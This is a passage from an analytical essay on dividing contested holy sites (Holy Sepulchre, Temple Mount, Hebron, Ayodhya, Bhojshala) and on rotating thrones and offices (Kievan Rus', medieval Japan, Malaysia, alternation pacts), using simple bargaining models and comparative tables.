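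The communities can do a good deal without anyone keeping the peace for them. They settle most timetables between themselves, and they negotiated the floor restoration. In 2018 the three major communities closed the church together in protest at Israeli tax and land measures, and reopened it after the government suspended the measures. But they have done all this in a city with a police force, and they have never been without one long enough to show whether they could manage alone. Catholics were still claiming the position of 1740 when Cust wrote, so they had kept to the rules for decades without accepting that the rules were just. This fits Powell's view that enforcement can be enough. It does little to undermine Hassner's view, because sultans imposed the division on communities that could not agree on one.

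### Decay, inequality and fewer deaths

Cust blamed the Status Quo for the dirt and dilapidation in much of the church. The worst case may be the rooftop monastery, where neither side would let the other repair anything or share the cost. An AsiaNews report, *Jerusalem*, warned that its chapels and cells could collapse on the monks and visitors. Cust also considered fire a constant danger in the galleries and storerooms. The public has only one way out. Some Catholics hoped to reopen a second doorway, which Saladin had walled up, but the Orthodox opposed this because it would have exposed the site of the crusader kings' tombs.

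The freeze also made old inequalities permanent. The smaller communities had lost most of their places because they could not pay what Ottoman officials demanded, and the decree of 1852 kept it that way. When repairs were discussed in 1938, the Copts and the Syrian Orthodox tried to raise money for a share of the work, but the three major communities insisted that they alone owned the building and should repair it.

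The fighting has, however, become less deadly. In 1810, according to The Tablet (2023), Armenian monks shot dead eight workmen whom the Orthodox had sent to repair the Edicule. The brawls of 2002 and 2008 ended in hospital visits and arrests. Better policing may deserve as much credit as the Status Quo, which did not prevent the bloodshed of 1901. But the Status Quo gives the police rules to enforce, and Israeli officials still use Cust's handbook for the Christian sites. For the three major communities, which can now also agree on repairs, the arrangement seems worth its drawbacks. The Ethiopians and the Copts have also had to live with decay, but their dispute remains unsettled.

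## Dividing other holy places by space, by hours or by court ruling

None of the six communities in the Holy Sepulchre commands the police who keep order there. At many other contested holy places, one claimant has the state's backing and could take the whole site.

In the earlier example of A and B, suppose A controls the police and the courts, so that its chance of winning a fight over the site is 0.95 instead of 0.6. If each side still loses 0.1 by fighting, a fight is worth 0.85 to A and -0.05 to B. A will refuse any split that leaves B more than 0.15, and B would rather take nothing than fight. But if riots, boycotts or a quarrel with a neighbouring state raised A's losses to 0.5, a fight would be worth only 0.45 to A, and it would accept half.

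A weak claimant's share should therefore depend on how much trouble it or its friends abroad can cause. Five arrangements allow a rough test:

| Site | Division | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Temple Mount (Haram al-Sharif), Jerusalem | Muslims run the site and pray there; since 1967 others may visit at set hours but not pray | Israeli police, with Islamic trust staff inside |
| Cave of the Patriarchs (Ibrahimi Mosque), Hebron | Separate halls since 1994; each side has the whole building on ten days a year | Israeli soldiers and police |
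| Site of the Babri Masjid, Ayodhya | A third each to one Muslim and two Hindu parties (2010, never carried out); all to the Hindu side (2019) | Indian courts and government |
| Bhojshala, Dhar | Hindus on Tuesdays and at one festival, Muslims for two hours on Fridays (2003 to May 2026) | Archaeological Survey of India, with local police |
| Shared churches, Germany and Alsace | Often the choir to Catholics and the nave to Protestants, with services at different hours | Princes and kings at first, later mostly the parishes |

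### Visitors who began to pray

Israel captured the Temple Mount in June 1967 with the rest of East Jerusalem. Jews revere it as the site of their two ancient Temples, and Muslims pray there at the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, left the site to the Waqf, an Islamic trust that answers to Jordan. The Week's *Ben-Gvir's Al-Aqsa visit* (2026) describes a compromise in which Israel controls security and Jordan controls internal affairs. In its 1994 peace treaty with Jordan, Israel agreed to respect Jordan's special role at Jerusalem's Muslim shrines.

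Dayan's restraint required little sacrifice from Israel at first, because few Jews wanted to pray there. The Chief Rabbinate forbade Jews to enter, fearing that they would step on ground where only the high priest had been allowed to walk.

Muslims have also been able to make a change more trouble to Israel than it was worth, even though they could not overpower the police. In July 2017, after gunmen killed two Israeli policemen at one of the gates, Israel put metal detectors at the entrances. Thousands of Muslims refused to walk through them and prayed in the streets, and Jordan protested. Israel removed the detectors within two weeks.

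The ban on Jewish prayer has weakened more gradually. As more religious nationalists came to reject the Rabbinate's view, Jewish visits rose from under 6,000 in 2009 to more than 50,000 in 2022, by activists' counts. Itamar Ben Gvir, who took charge of the police as national security minister at the end of 2022, wants Jews to be able to pray there. He prayed there openly in August 2025 on Tisha B'Av, the fast that mourns the Temples, and Prime Minister Netanyahu's office said afterwards that the rules had not changed.

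Ben Gvir returned for the same fast on 23 July 2026. i24NEWS's *Thousands of Jews visit Temple Mount for Tisha B'Av* (2026) reports that Jordan and the Palestinian Authority condemned the visits, while Israeli officials defended them as religious freedom. Naharnet's *Israeli far-right minister leads hundreds to Al-Aqsa on Jewish mourning day* (2026) quotes Ben Gvir as saying in a video from the site that Jews there "feel that they are the rightful owners".

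Police have also let Jewish men pray with prayer books on the Temple Mount for the first time. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish men permitted to pray on Temple Mount with prayer books*, the journalist Arnon Segal called this an initial experiment, meant to ensure that the Middle East "doesn't lose its mind".

Small experiments suit the stronger side because, as in Powell's account of shifting power, no single step is worth a fight for the other side. Metal detectors affected every Muslim worshipper at once, whereas a prayer book in a visitor's hand is hard to turn into a crisis. Jordan cannot simply ignore the changes, since its monarchy's religious standing depends partly on its custodianship, and there is a risk to the country's stability, according to The Week. But so far it has mostly protested. The Waqf still runs the mosques in 2026, though it can no longer count on the police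 to stop Jews from praying.

### Separate rooms in Hebron

Jews and Muslims both believe that Abraham and his family are buried in the Cave of the Patriarchs. For about seven centuries Muslim rulers kept Jews out of the building above it, letting them go no further than the seventh step outside. Israel captured Hebron in 1967 and let Jews in, and for a generation the two communities prayed there under a changing timetable.

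On 25 February 1994 Baruch Goldstein, a Jewish settler, shot dead 29 Muslims at prayer in the Tomb of the Patriarchs, or Ibrahimi Mosque, in Hebron. An Israeli commission of inquiry under Meir Shamgar, the president of the Supreme Court, recommended keeping Jewish and Muslim worshippers completely apart. The building reopened that November with a new division. Muslims have the largest hall, that of Isaac and Rebecca, while Jews have the halls beside the monuments to Abraham and Sarah and to Jacob and Leah. Abraham's monument stands between the two parts, and each side sees it through its own barred window.

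Jews have the whole building on ten days a year, mostly holy days, and Muslims have it on ten others. This lets each side pray in the other's rooms, but it requires twenty handovers a year, and the Israeli army makes sure each one happens.

The two communities disagree about who received more of the building. According to many Jewish accounts, Muslims control about four-fifths of it, while according to Palestinian accounts, Jews received more than three-fifths. They must be counting different things, perhaps courtyards and passages. Either way, Muslims lost rooms where they had prayed for centuries, after a massacre in which they were the victims. The separation has probably saved lives, because no killing on that scale has happened inside since 1994, but it also rewarded the community the killer came from.

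Outsiders have done little to maintain the arrangement. Unarmed international observers monitored Hebron from 1997 until Israel ended their mandate in 2019, but they had no power to give orders.

The rooms and reserved days have changed less than control over the building. In 2020 Israel took land beside it for a lift for disabled visitors, over the objections of the Palestinian municipality, which held planning powers under a 1997 agreement. In February 2026 Israel's security cabinet decided to transfer those powers at the site to the Civil Administration, the Israeli military body that governs much of the West Bank. A lift is a reasonable addition to a shrine, but once one side can approve building work without asking the other, a division into rooms protects the weaker side only as long as the stronger side chooses not to alter the building.

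### A third each at Ayodhya, then all to one side

In the northern Indian town of Ayodhya, a mosque called the Babri Masjid stood where many Hindus believe the god Ram was born. In the 1850s British officials put a railing through the grounds. Muslims prayed in the mosque and Hindus worshipped in the outer courtyard. This arrangement lasted about ninety years, despite a riot in 1934 that damaged the mosque.

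It ended two years after India became independent. On the night of 22 December 1949, Hindus carried idols of Ram into the mosque. Local officials said removing the idols would cause bloodshed. They locked the building and let priests tend the idols, and Muslims never prayed there again. On 6 December 1992 a Hindu crowd demolished the mosque, and about 2,000 people, most of them Muslims, died in the riots that followed across India.

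In September 2010 the Allahabad High Court, by two judges to one, divided the disputed 2.77 acres at Ayodhya equally between three parties: a Muslim endowment board, a Hindu monastic order, and the god Ram, who can own property under Indian law through human representatives. None of them had asked for a division, and all three appealed. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling in May 2011. The division never took effect, so it is not evidence of whether Hindus and Muslims could have shared the site.

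On 9 November 2019 five Supreme Court judges unanimously gave the whole site to the deity, through a trust that the government would set up. They found that the Hindus had the stronger evidence of possession, and thought that dividing the site would not bring lasting peace. They also held that the Muslims' expulsion in 1949 and the demolition in 1992 were illegal, and ordered the authorities to give the Muslim board five acres elsewhere in Ayodhya.

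Defenders of the ruling say it compensated the losing side and closed a case dating from 1950. The Muslim board accepted the land it was given as compensation and did not ask for a review. The riots of 1992 did not recur, although the police presence was heavy. Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended the new temple's consecration in January 2024.

The compensation has worked less well than the award. The five acres are at Dhannipur, a village about 25 kilometres from the temple, and by late 2025 nobody had begun to build the mosque. Some Muslim politicians, such as Asaduddin Owaisi, rejected the land as charity. The sacred-value experiments suggest such offers can insult people who hold a site sacred, though land for worship is closer to what was lost than cash would have been.

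Critics see the ruling as a victory for the majority that rewarded people who broke the law. The judges condemned the demolition but gave the site to the side that carried it out. The critics also say the ruling raised the hopes of Hindu litigants elsewhere and encouraged new claims.

Indian law already had a rule to prevent this. The Places of Worship Act of 1991 fixes the religious character of each place of worship as it was at independence on 15 August 1947, and bars lawsuits to change it. Parliament exempted Ayodhya, where the dispute was already in court, and ancient monuments protected under a 1958 law. In 2019 the Supreme Court praised the Act as a safeguard of secularism. Later suits should have failed under the Act if the award was the exception its defenders describe, but if it encouraged new claims, the claimants should have relied on it and won something similar.

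### The weekday rule at Bhojshala

Bhojshala, in the central Indian town of Dhar, is an old monument that Hindus regard as a temple and school of the goddess Saraswati, and Muslims as the Kamal Maula Mosque. The Archaeological Survey of India, the government body that looks after ancient monuments, divided its use by time on 7 April 2003. SCC Online's *MP HC Examines Bhojshala's Religious Character As On 15 August 1947* sets out the terms. Muslims could pray from 1 to 3 p.m. on Fridays. Hindus could enter from sunrise to sunset on Tuesdays, bringing a flower or two and a few grains of rice, and could hold their ceremonies on Basant Panchami, a spring festival of Saraswati.

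This rotation had an advantage over most of those in the theory because each turn was too short for anyone to fortify the site or settle in, and the Survey held it the rest of the time. Its weakness was that Basant Panchami sometimes falls on a Friday, an overlap that led to clashes in 2013. When the two coincided again on 23 January 2026, the Supreme Court ordered separate spaces inside the complex for the two communities, as Lokmat Times' *SC orders separate spaces for Hindu rituals and Namaz* (2026) reports.

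The weekday rule could be adjusted for an awkward Friday and might have lasted for decades, but in 2022 the Hindu Front for Justice went to court to end it. By March 2024 the Survey no longer firmly defended its own order. According to the Madhya Pradesh High Court (2024), the Survey's lawyer argued that the order had apparently overlooked a report of 1902–03 that identified an earlier temple on the site. The court ordered a new survey. In January 2026 the Supreme Court told both communities to keep to the weekday rule until the High Court decided the case (quoted in Supreme Court of India, *Maulana Kamaluddin Welfare Society versus Hindu Front for Justice*, 2026).

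On 15 May 2026 the High Court declared the site a temple of Saraswati and cancelled the 2003 order. It relied on the new survey and on principles from the Ayodhya judgment, and held that the 1991 Act did not apply, because Bhojshala is a protected monument. Two days later News On AIR (2026), India's public radio news service, reported that the Survey had given Hindus unrestricted access.

The judges also adopted a weaker version of the Ayodhya remedy. At Ayodhya, the Supreme Court ordered the authorities to provide five acres of land. The Pioneer's *SC to hear pleas against MP High Court verdict on Bhojshala complex* (2026) reports that Dhar's Muslims are only allowed to ask the state government for land in the district.

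The Supreme Court refused in July to suspend the ruling while it considered the Muslims' appeals. *SC Refuses Stay on MP HC Bhojshala Verdict* (IANS, 2026) reports that the court told the state to provide an open space near the monument for Friday prayers from 1 to 3 p.m. This kept the Muslims' two-hour prayer time but moved them out of the monument itself. The court also barred structural changes to the building without its permission.

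After the Muslim side complained that officials had picked a site 1.3 kilometres away, the court issued a second order allowing prayers on land belonging to the shrine next door, according to The Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Allows Friday Prayers On Adjacent Dargah Land In Dhar Bhojshala*. On Friday 21 August the authorities deployed about 1,000 security personnel and drones, and set separate routes for the two communities, according to Prokerala's *Bhojshala ceremonies conclude peacefully amid tight security in Dhar* (2026).

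Four days later, shops in Dhar closed for half a day at the request of Hindu organizations, which had already won the building. The organizations also wanted clearer boundaries for the monument and an end to Friday prayers even on the neighbouring plot, according to Prokerala's *Bandh in Dhar over Bhojshala dispute* (2026).

The case is still open. On 29 October the Supreme Court gave the parties four weeks to file documents in four petitions against the ruling, according to Nai Dunia (2026), a Hindi newspaper. Muslims were still praying each Friday on the plot behind the monument.

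### How far Ayodhya is to blame

Bhojshala is the clearest evidence for the critics, but other suits also support their case. In Mathura, Hindus began filing suits against the Shahi Idgah mosque in September 2020, less than a year after the Ayodhya ruling, and in August 2024 the Allahabad High Court let them proceed. In Varanasi, five women sued in 2021 for the right to worship at the Gyanvapi mosque, and in January 2024 a judge allowed Hindu prayers in its cellar.

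The 1991 Act has stopped less than its wording suggests. In 2022 Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, one of the five judges in the Ayodhya case, remarked during a hearing on Gyanvapi that the Act did not necessarily stop a court from finding out a site's religious character. That left room for courts to order surveys. A survey cannot by itself transfer a mosque, but it can produce evidence for the next lawsuit, and it can lead to violence. In November 2024 a judge ordered a survey of the mosque in Sambhal the same day Hindus filed suit. When surveyors returned a few days later, at least four people died in clashes. The mosque's committee challenged the order in the Supreme Court, which reserved judgment in September 2026, according to Bakshi (2026), in *Supreme Court Reserves Judgment On Sambhal Mosque Committee's Plea Against Survey Order*.

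The exemption for monuments may matter even more. The Sambhal mosque is also a protected monument, as are many of India's oldest mosques. If the Supreme Court accepts the High Court's reasoning on Bhojshala, the Act will give the least protection to the medieval buildings that Hindu groups are most likely to claim.

Defenders of the Ayodhya ruling can cite some restraint since then. In December 2024 the Supreme Court told lower courts not to register new suits or order surveys while it considered challenges to the Act. The same month Mohan Bhagwat, who leads the RSS, the main Hindu nationalist organization, criticized people who raised similar disputes at new sites.

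The demands also predate the 2019 ruling, so it cannot have created them. Hindu campaigners had named Varanasi and Mathura alongside Ayodhya since the 1980s, and the quarrel at Bhojshala was already serious enough in 2003 to need a timetable. A Hindu nationalist government has held power in Delhi since 2014, which would have encouraged litigants whatever the judges had decided.

On balance, the critics have the better case. The award ended the dispute over one plot, but it gave judges a pattern to follow at Bhojshala, and the Act that was supposed to make Ayodhya an exception did not protect the weekday rule there. The critics' case would be much weaker if the Supreme Court restored that rule.

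### Churches with two congregations

Catholics and Protestants in the German lands and Alsace shared hundreds of churches, often because a ruler required it. In the 1680s Louis XIV, a Catholic, ordered Protestants in Alsace to give Catholics the choir of their church wherever at least seven Catholic families lived in the parish. The two congregations held services at separate hours. The Protestants had good reason to fear losing the rest of the building too.

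From 1706 a wall in the Church of the Holy Spirit in Heidelberg, the capital of the Palatinate, separated the Catholics in the choir from the Protestants in the nave. In 1719 the Catholic elector, Karl Philipp, seized the nave and had the wall pulled down. Prussia and other Protestant states retaliated against Catholics in their own territories. Within a year Karl Philipp gave the nave back, and he moved his court to Mannheim. The wall went up again and came down for good in 1936.

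The elector controlled Heidelberg as firmly as Israel controls Hebron, but Protestant rulers could retaliate against other Catholics for what he did there. Muslims in Dhar have no foreign protector with similar leverage over the Indian government.

Germany also used a cut-off date, with the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 settling many disputes over church property according to who had held it on 1 January 1624. As in India, an exception caused much of the later trouble. When France gave back German territory in 1697, the Treaty of Ryswick kept Catholic worship in places where the French had introduced it, and Catholics used this clause to claim a share of Protestant churches.

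Most of the shared churches eventually went to a single congregation, usually peacefully. The other congregation moved out when the parish could afford a second building. Around fifty churches in Alsace and about sixty in Germany still have two congregations. One is the cathedral at Bautzen in Saxony, where Catholics use the choir and Lutherans the nave, with a screen between them. The shared churches mostly did not meet Hassner's condition that a holy place must have no substitute. A Lutheran who lost the use of a village church could worship just as well in a new one across the road, but for Hindus who believe that Ram was born at one spot in Ayodhya, a site in Dhannipur could not replace it.

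## Taking turns on a throne: royal rotation from Kyiv to Malaysia

Two branches of a royal family cannot settle a dispute by creating a second throne, as quarrelling congregations can sometimes do by building a second church. They must either reign together, as Andorra's princes do, or take turns, in which case any ruler's death might start a war. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes European successions between 1000 and 1800 as violent moments, marked by civil wars and wars between states.

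### Brothers before sons in Kievan Rus'

Kievan Rus' was a medieval state to which Ukraine, Belarus and Russia all trace their origins. In the traditional account, its throne passed from brother to brother, and then to the eldest son of the eldest brother who had ruled. This rule is called *agnatic seniority*. Suppose that a ruler leaves three sons, who have two sons each:

| Brother | His sons |
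|---|---|
| Ivan | Lev, Fyodor |
| Pavel | Pyotr, Semyon |
| Yuri | Dmitri, Nikita |

If everyone lived long enough, the throne would go to Ivan, Pavel and Yuri, then to their sons Lev, Fyodor, Pyotr, Semyon, Dmitri and Nikita. Three claimants have become six, and if each of the six has two sons, there will be twelve. Suppose Pavel dies while Ivan is still on the throne. Because Pavel never ruled, his sons Pyotr and Semyon lose their places, and so do their descendants. Historians call a prince excluded in this way an *izgoi*.

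Early deaths keep the queue short, but they also create princes with little to lose. Even a prince who keeps his place in the queue may gain nothing from it. If every reign lasted nine years, Nikita would come to the throne 72 years after Ivan did. He would almost certainly be dead by then, and his sons would have no claim, so he might do better to raise an army.

Rostislav, a grandson of Yaroslav the Wise, lost his place in this way. His father died in 1052, two years before Yaroslav. In 1064 Rostislav seized Tmutarakan, a principality on the Black Sea, and a Byzantine official poisoned him soon afterwards.

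In the traditional account, princes also moved up through a ranking of lesser towns as places above them fell vacant. One death in Kyiv could therefore set off several handovers, and someone might resist each one.

In October 1097, after four years of war, the leading princes met at Liubech, north of Kyiv, and agreed that each would keep his father's lands. Sviatopolk kept Kyiv, his cousin Vladimir Monomakh kept Pereiaslavl, and another cousin, Oleg, shared the Chernigov lands with his brothers. This was closer to partition than to rotation, since sons would inherit and nobody would have to move. Within weeks, Sviatopolk and a prince named Davyd, who had also been at Liubech, captured and blinded Rostislav's son Vasilko. The princes met again in 1100 and took Davyd's principality from him, but Sviatopolk, who sat among the judges, kept Kyiv.

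Liubech left the succession to Kyiv unsettled. When Sviatopolk died in 1113, the agreement favoured his son, while seniority arguably favoured Oleg and his brothers. The people of Kyiv rioted and called in Monomakh, whose claim was weaker under either rule. In 1169 a coalition of eleven princes sacked the city.

An orderly rotation may never have existed in Rus'. The historian Sergei Soloviev proposed the idea in 1860, and scholars still dispute whether the early principalities had any system of succession. In 1073 two of Yaroslav's sons drove their elder brother Iziaslav out of Kyiv rather than wait their turn. If the doubters are right, nobody in Rus' really tried rotation, so its wars are weak evidence about whether rotation can work.

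### Two imperial lines in Japan

The alternation in Japan is better documented. Emperor Go-Saga gave up the throne to his son Go-Fukakusa in 1246, and in 1260 had him abdicate in favor of a younger brother, Kameyama. When Go-Saga died in 1272, he left the shogunate, the military government in Kamakura, to decide whose descendants should reign. Go-Fukakusa's descendants became known as the senior line and Kameyama's as the junior line.

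The throne was worth having even though the shogunate had the army, because a retired emperor, usually the father of the reigning one, ran the court and decided many appointments and lawsuits. A line that gave up the throne normally lost control of the court too, although it kept its large estates.

| Emperor | Line | Reign |
|---|---|---|
| Kameyama | Junior | 1260–74 |
| Go-Uda | Junior | 1274–87 |
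| Fushimi | Senior | 1287–98 |
| Go-Fushimi | Senior | 1298–1301 |
| Go-Nijō | Junior | 1301–08 |
| Hanazono | Senior | 1308–18 |
| Go-Daigo | Junior | from 1318 |

Each line had two emperors in a row before the throne began to pass to the other line at every succession. The shogunate pressed the lines to agree on terms in 1317. In the usual account, they were to alternate, with reigns of about ten years, though some historians doubt that the two sides ever formally accepted this. Go-Daigo would reign next, followed by his nephew Kuniyoshi, also of the junior line, and then by a prince of the senior line.

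These terms left no turn for Go-Daigo's sons. Alternating between two lines does not settle who should represent each line, and the junior line now had two branches competing for its turn. When Kuniyoshi died in 1326, the shogunate made the senior line's prince heir. Go-Daigo did not step down after ten years, and in 1331 the shogunate discovered that he was plotting against it. It put the senior line's Kōgon on the throne and exiled Go-Daigo in 1332.

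Go-Daigo escaped in 1333, and generals who took his side destroyed the shogunate. One of them, Ashikaga Takauji, soon turned against him and in 1336 enthroned another emperor from the senior line. Go-Daigo fled south to the mountains of Yoshino, where he set up a rival court. The two courts fought for more than fifty years.

In the settlement of 1392, the southern emperor handed over the imperial regalia (the sacred objects that marked the rightful ruler) on the understanding that the two lines would alternate again. But the northern emperor's son succeeded him in 1412, and the southern line never got its turn. This is a clear example of the commitment problem, since the southern court gave up its best bargaining chip before the other side had to do anything.

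For nearly sixty years after Go-Saga's death, the lines quarrelled without going to war with each other. This was largely because the shogunate could decide whose turn it was and remove an emperor who refused to step down, and the arrangement collapsed when the shogunate fell.

### The case for a single line

Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, avoids taking turns. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested whether it kept rulers safer, using records of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

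The economist Gordon Tullock argued that a ruler faces a dilemma over succession. If he has no clear heir, his nobles expect a struggle when he dies and have reason to strike first. If he names one, the heir has a reason to get rid of him. A son is usually young enough to wait, but a brother of nearly the same age may have to seize the throne if he wants to hold it for long.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Seniority |
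|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Overthrown by domestic enemies | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap to successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell found that, at any given point in a reign, a monarch under primogeniture had a 75 per cent lower risk of being overthrown than an elected one. Those overthrown include monarchs whom domestic enemies murdered or forced to abdicate, and those who died in civil wars. The risk was still 63 per cent lower after the researchers allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

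Perhaps only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture. To test this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods under different succession rules within each of twelve states. A king's risk of being deposed was still 66 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election, and more than twice as high under seniority as under election. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between countries, but a state may have changed its rule just as its kings were growing stronger for other reasons. The study also counts a succession law only if a succession followed it and the new ruler kept the throne for a year. This excludes failed attempts to establish primogeniture, which probably makes the rule look safer than it was.

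The evidence about brothers is less convincing. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been overthrown as those succeeded by sons. But rebels who overthrow a king have good reason to keep his son off the throne, so the overthrow may explain why a brother succeeded him.

Primogeniture also had drawbacks, because it put children and incompetents on thrones. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, states that used it lost more rulers to foreign enemies than other states did, but they did better in the long run. Of the 19 states that used it throughout, ten were still independent at the end of the period and only one had fallen to conquest. All eleven that kept to election or seniority had lost their independence, nine of them by conquest.

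Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarizes a later book on 27 European monarchies, which looked at both coups against kings and civil wars over who would succeed them. Both were less common under primogeniture.

All this is strong evidence against passing a crown from brother to brother, but weaker evidence against rotation in general. Every monarch in the study had the right to reign for life, so the next in line could bring his turn forward by killing the king. A fixed term removes much of that temptation, because the successor knows when his turn will come.

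### Nine rulers and a five-year crown

Malaysia has rotated its kingship since its predecessor, Malaya, became independent in 1957. Nine of its thirteen states have royal rulers, most of them sultans. The nine rulers choose one of themselves as king, or Yang di-Pertuan Agong, for five years. A ruler who has served cannot stand again until rulers from all the other states have had a turn.

The first order ranked the rulers by how long each had reigned in his state. The sultan of Johor came first but declined because he was 84. The sultan of Pahang was next, but the others rejected him five times, partly because of his marriages to entertainers. They then elected the ruler of Negeri Sembilan by eight votes to one. The first round of nine kings ended in 1994, and the states have followed the same order since, regardless of how long each ruler has reigned.

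The rulers vote by secret ballot on one candidate at a time, marking whether he is suitable, and he needs five votes. They all use the same pen and ink on unnumbered papers, which officials then destroy in front of them. The secrecy presumably makes it easier to turn down a neighbour without starting a feud. The order of rotation is only a custom, so the rulers can pass over someone they consider unfit, which a rule of pure seniority would not allow.

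The king must follow the cabinet's advice on most matters. If he withholds consent from a bill, it becomes law after 30 days. But he can refuse to dissolve parliament, and he chooses the prime minister by judging who commands a majority. While he reigns, a regent takes over most of his duties in his home state.

In January 2019 Sultan Muhammad V of Kelantan became the first king to abdicate, just over two years into his term. He gave no public reason, though the press had reported that he had married a Russian former beauty queen. Pahang came next in the order, but its sultan was seriously ill, so the royal family replaced him with his son Abdullah. The rulers elected Abdullah king less than three weeks after the abdication. He served his full term, and Sultan Ibrahim of Johor succeeded him on 31 January 2024. Ibrahim was still king when he received the other rulers in October 2026, according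 to The Star's *King welcomes rulers to 273rd conference of rulers meeting* (2026).

### Little power, or a throne to go home to

One explanation for this record is that a Malaysian king gives up too little to be worth fighting over. Another is that, unlike an elected leader leaving office, he returns to a throne in his own state, where he normally reigns for life. Even Muhammad V went back to being sultan of Kelantan.

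The king's office has become more powerful in recent years. *Malaysia's rulers could decide Negeri Sembilan's royal feud* (Teoh, 2026) counts at least three occasions since 2020 when the king stepped in to pick a prime minister. Sultan Abdullah made three such choices, in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and still left office when his term ended. So rotation can work even when the office is not purely ceremonial. But choosing a prime minister did not give Abdullah an army of his own or a way to extend his term, so rotation may depend less on how much power a king has than on whether he can use it to stay in office.

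After Liubech, most of the leading princes of Rus' could expect to pass their lands to their sons, but they still fought over Kyiv because it brought wealth and soldiers. In Japan, the emperor had little military power, and the imperial lines alternated even though they had no other throne to retire to, but they needed the shogunate to make them do it. These comparisons suggest that Malaysia's rotation depends more on the limited power of the office than on each ruler having a secure throne at home. They are only two cases, though, and Malaysia's fixed terms, federal courts and a police force that no ruler commands may also help explain it.

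Succession within the states is not always secure, either. Seven of the nine states use primogeniture, but in Perak the throne rotates among three branches of the royal family, and in Negeri Sembilan four chieftains elect the ruler from one royal family (Kamarulzaman 2026, *Negeri Sembilan royal rumble*).

In April 2026 Negeri Sembilan's chieftains declared that they had removed their ruler, Tuanku Muhriz, after he confirmed the dismissal of one of them. On 5 June they tried to install Tunku Nadzaruddin, the previous ruler's son. Police blocked the gates of the venue, so they swore him in at a hotel in the neighbouring state of Melaka. A contest between cousins whose fathers had both ruled would have been familiar in Rus'. Muhriz's father ruled until 1967 and was succeeded by his younger half-brother, Nadzaruddin's father, before the throne returned to Muhriz in 2008.

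The dispute soon reached the other rulers. It was Muhriz's turn to chair their conference in June, but the meeting was postponed. Wanpa reported in *Mesyuarat Majlis Raja-Raja ditangguh* (2026) that the real reason was unknown. When the rulers met in October, they invited Muhriz and not his rival, according to Malaysiakini's *Tuanku Muhriz's position reinforced with invitation to Conference of Rulers* (2026). Muhriz planned to attend only a preliminary meeting without the king. Berita Harian's *Raja-Raja Melayu ingatkan pihak luar jangan politikkan pertikaian takhta Negeri Sembilan* (2026) reports that the rulers urged outsiders not to politicize the dispute.

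Nadzaruddin has since asked the High Court to declare him the rightful ruler, according to The Star's *Negri crisis* (2 December 2026). So far the quarrel has disrupted the rulers' meetings but not the kingship. Perak's turn comes next, in 2029, and Negeri Sembilan's should follow in 2034. If two men still claim Negeri Sembilan's throne then, the other rulers will have to decide which of them can be king.

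## Does the first holder hand over? Agreements to alternate in office

Unlike a Malaysian king, who still has the throne of his own state when he leaves office, a prime minister who makes way for a rival often has only the rival's promise. In Greek legend, the brothers Eteocles and Polynices agreed to rule Thebes in alternate years. Eteocles went first and refused to leave when his year ended, and both died in the war that followed.

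### What handing over is worth

In an invented example, a holder must decide on the last day of a turn whether to hand over the office. Holding it for ever is worth 1, and each year in office is worth nine-tenths of the year before. A refusal to leave succeeds with probability 0.6, and the holder then keeps the office for good. If the refusal fails, the holder never gets the office back. Refusing reduces the holder's payoff by 0.15 either way, so it is worth 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45.

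A holder who leaves gets the office back after the rival's turn, and again after each later one. With turns of *n* years, this is worth 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> / (1 + 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>):

| Length of each turn | Value of handing over | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.474 | 0.45 |
| 2 years | 0.448 | 0.45 |
| 4 years | 0.396 | 0.45 |

Agreements to alternate hold with one-year turns but narrowly fail with two-year turns. Four-year turns need an extra penalty of at least 0.054 for refusing to hand over. If the pact provides for only one swap, the holder gains nothing by handing over, and the penalty must be at least 0.45.

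Sharing some of the benefits of office at all times also helps. Suppose half the office's value lies in ministries and jobs that the two sides always split equally, and only the other half rotates. With four-year turns, a holder who leaves gets 0.25 from the shared posts and 0.198 from later turns, for a total of 0.448. This is almost as much as the holder would get by refusing to leave.

### Thirteen pacts

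The pacts below all concern a country's highest political office, date from after 1945 and lasted at least until the first holder took office. They include coalition deals, peace settlements and constitutional rules. They were chosen to show failures as well as successes, so the proportion that held can't be used to estimate how often such pacts hold.

| Pact | Promise | Outcome | What enforced it |
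|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 1958 | Liberals and Conservatives alternate as president every four years until 1974 | All three handovers took place | Constitution; equal shares of other posts |
| Israel, 1984 | Shimon Peres for 25 months, then Yitzhak Shamir | Peres handed over in October 1986 | Neither party could easily govern without the other |
| Israel, 2020 | Benjamin Netanyahu for 18 months, then Benny Gantz | Government fell after seven months | A constitutional law with a gap in it |
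| Israel, 2021 | Naftali Bennett for two years, then Yair Lapid | Lapid took over early, in July 2022, as caretaker | The same law and the coalition agreement |
| Burundi, 2001 | A Tutsi president for 18 months, then a Hutu | Handover on 30 April 2003 | African mediators, foreign troops and donors |
| Malaysia, 2018 | Mahathir Mohamad, then Anwar Ibrahim, on no fixed date | A third man took office in March 2020 | Goodwill within the coalition |
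| Ireland, 2020 | Micheál Martin until December 2022, then Leo Varadkar | Handover on 17 December 2022 | Each party needed the other's votes |
| Ireland, 2025 | Martin until November 2027, then Simon Harris | Martin still in his turn | Each party needs the other's votes |
| Romania, 2021 | A Liberal for 18 months, then a Social Democrat | Handover in June 2023, three weeks late | Each party needed the other's votes |
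| Romania, 2025 | A Liberal until April 2027, then a Social Democrat | Social Democrats brought the government down in May 2026 | The parties' votes, which did not suffice |
| Bulgaria, 2023 | Nikolai Denkov for nine months, then Mariya Gabriel | Denkov resigned, but Gabriel never took office | The parties' votes, which did not suffice |
| Comoros, 2001 | Three islands hold the presidency in turn | Three handovers, then a change of rules in 2018 | Constitution; African Union pressure |
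| Bosnia, since 1996 | The chair of a three-member presidency rotates every eight months | Still rotating | Constitution; international supervision |

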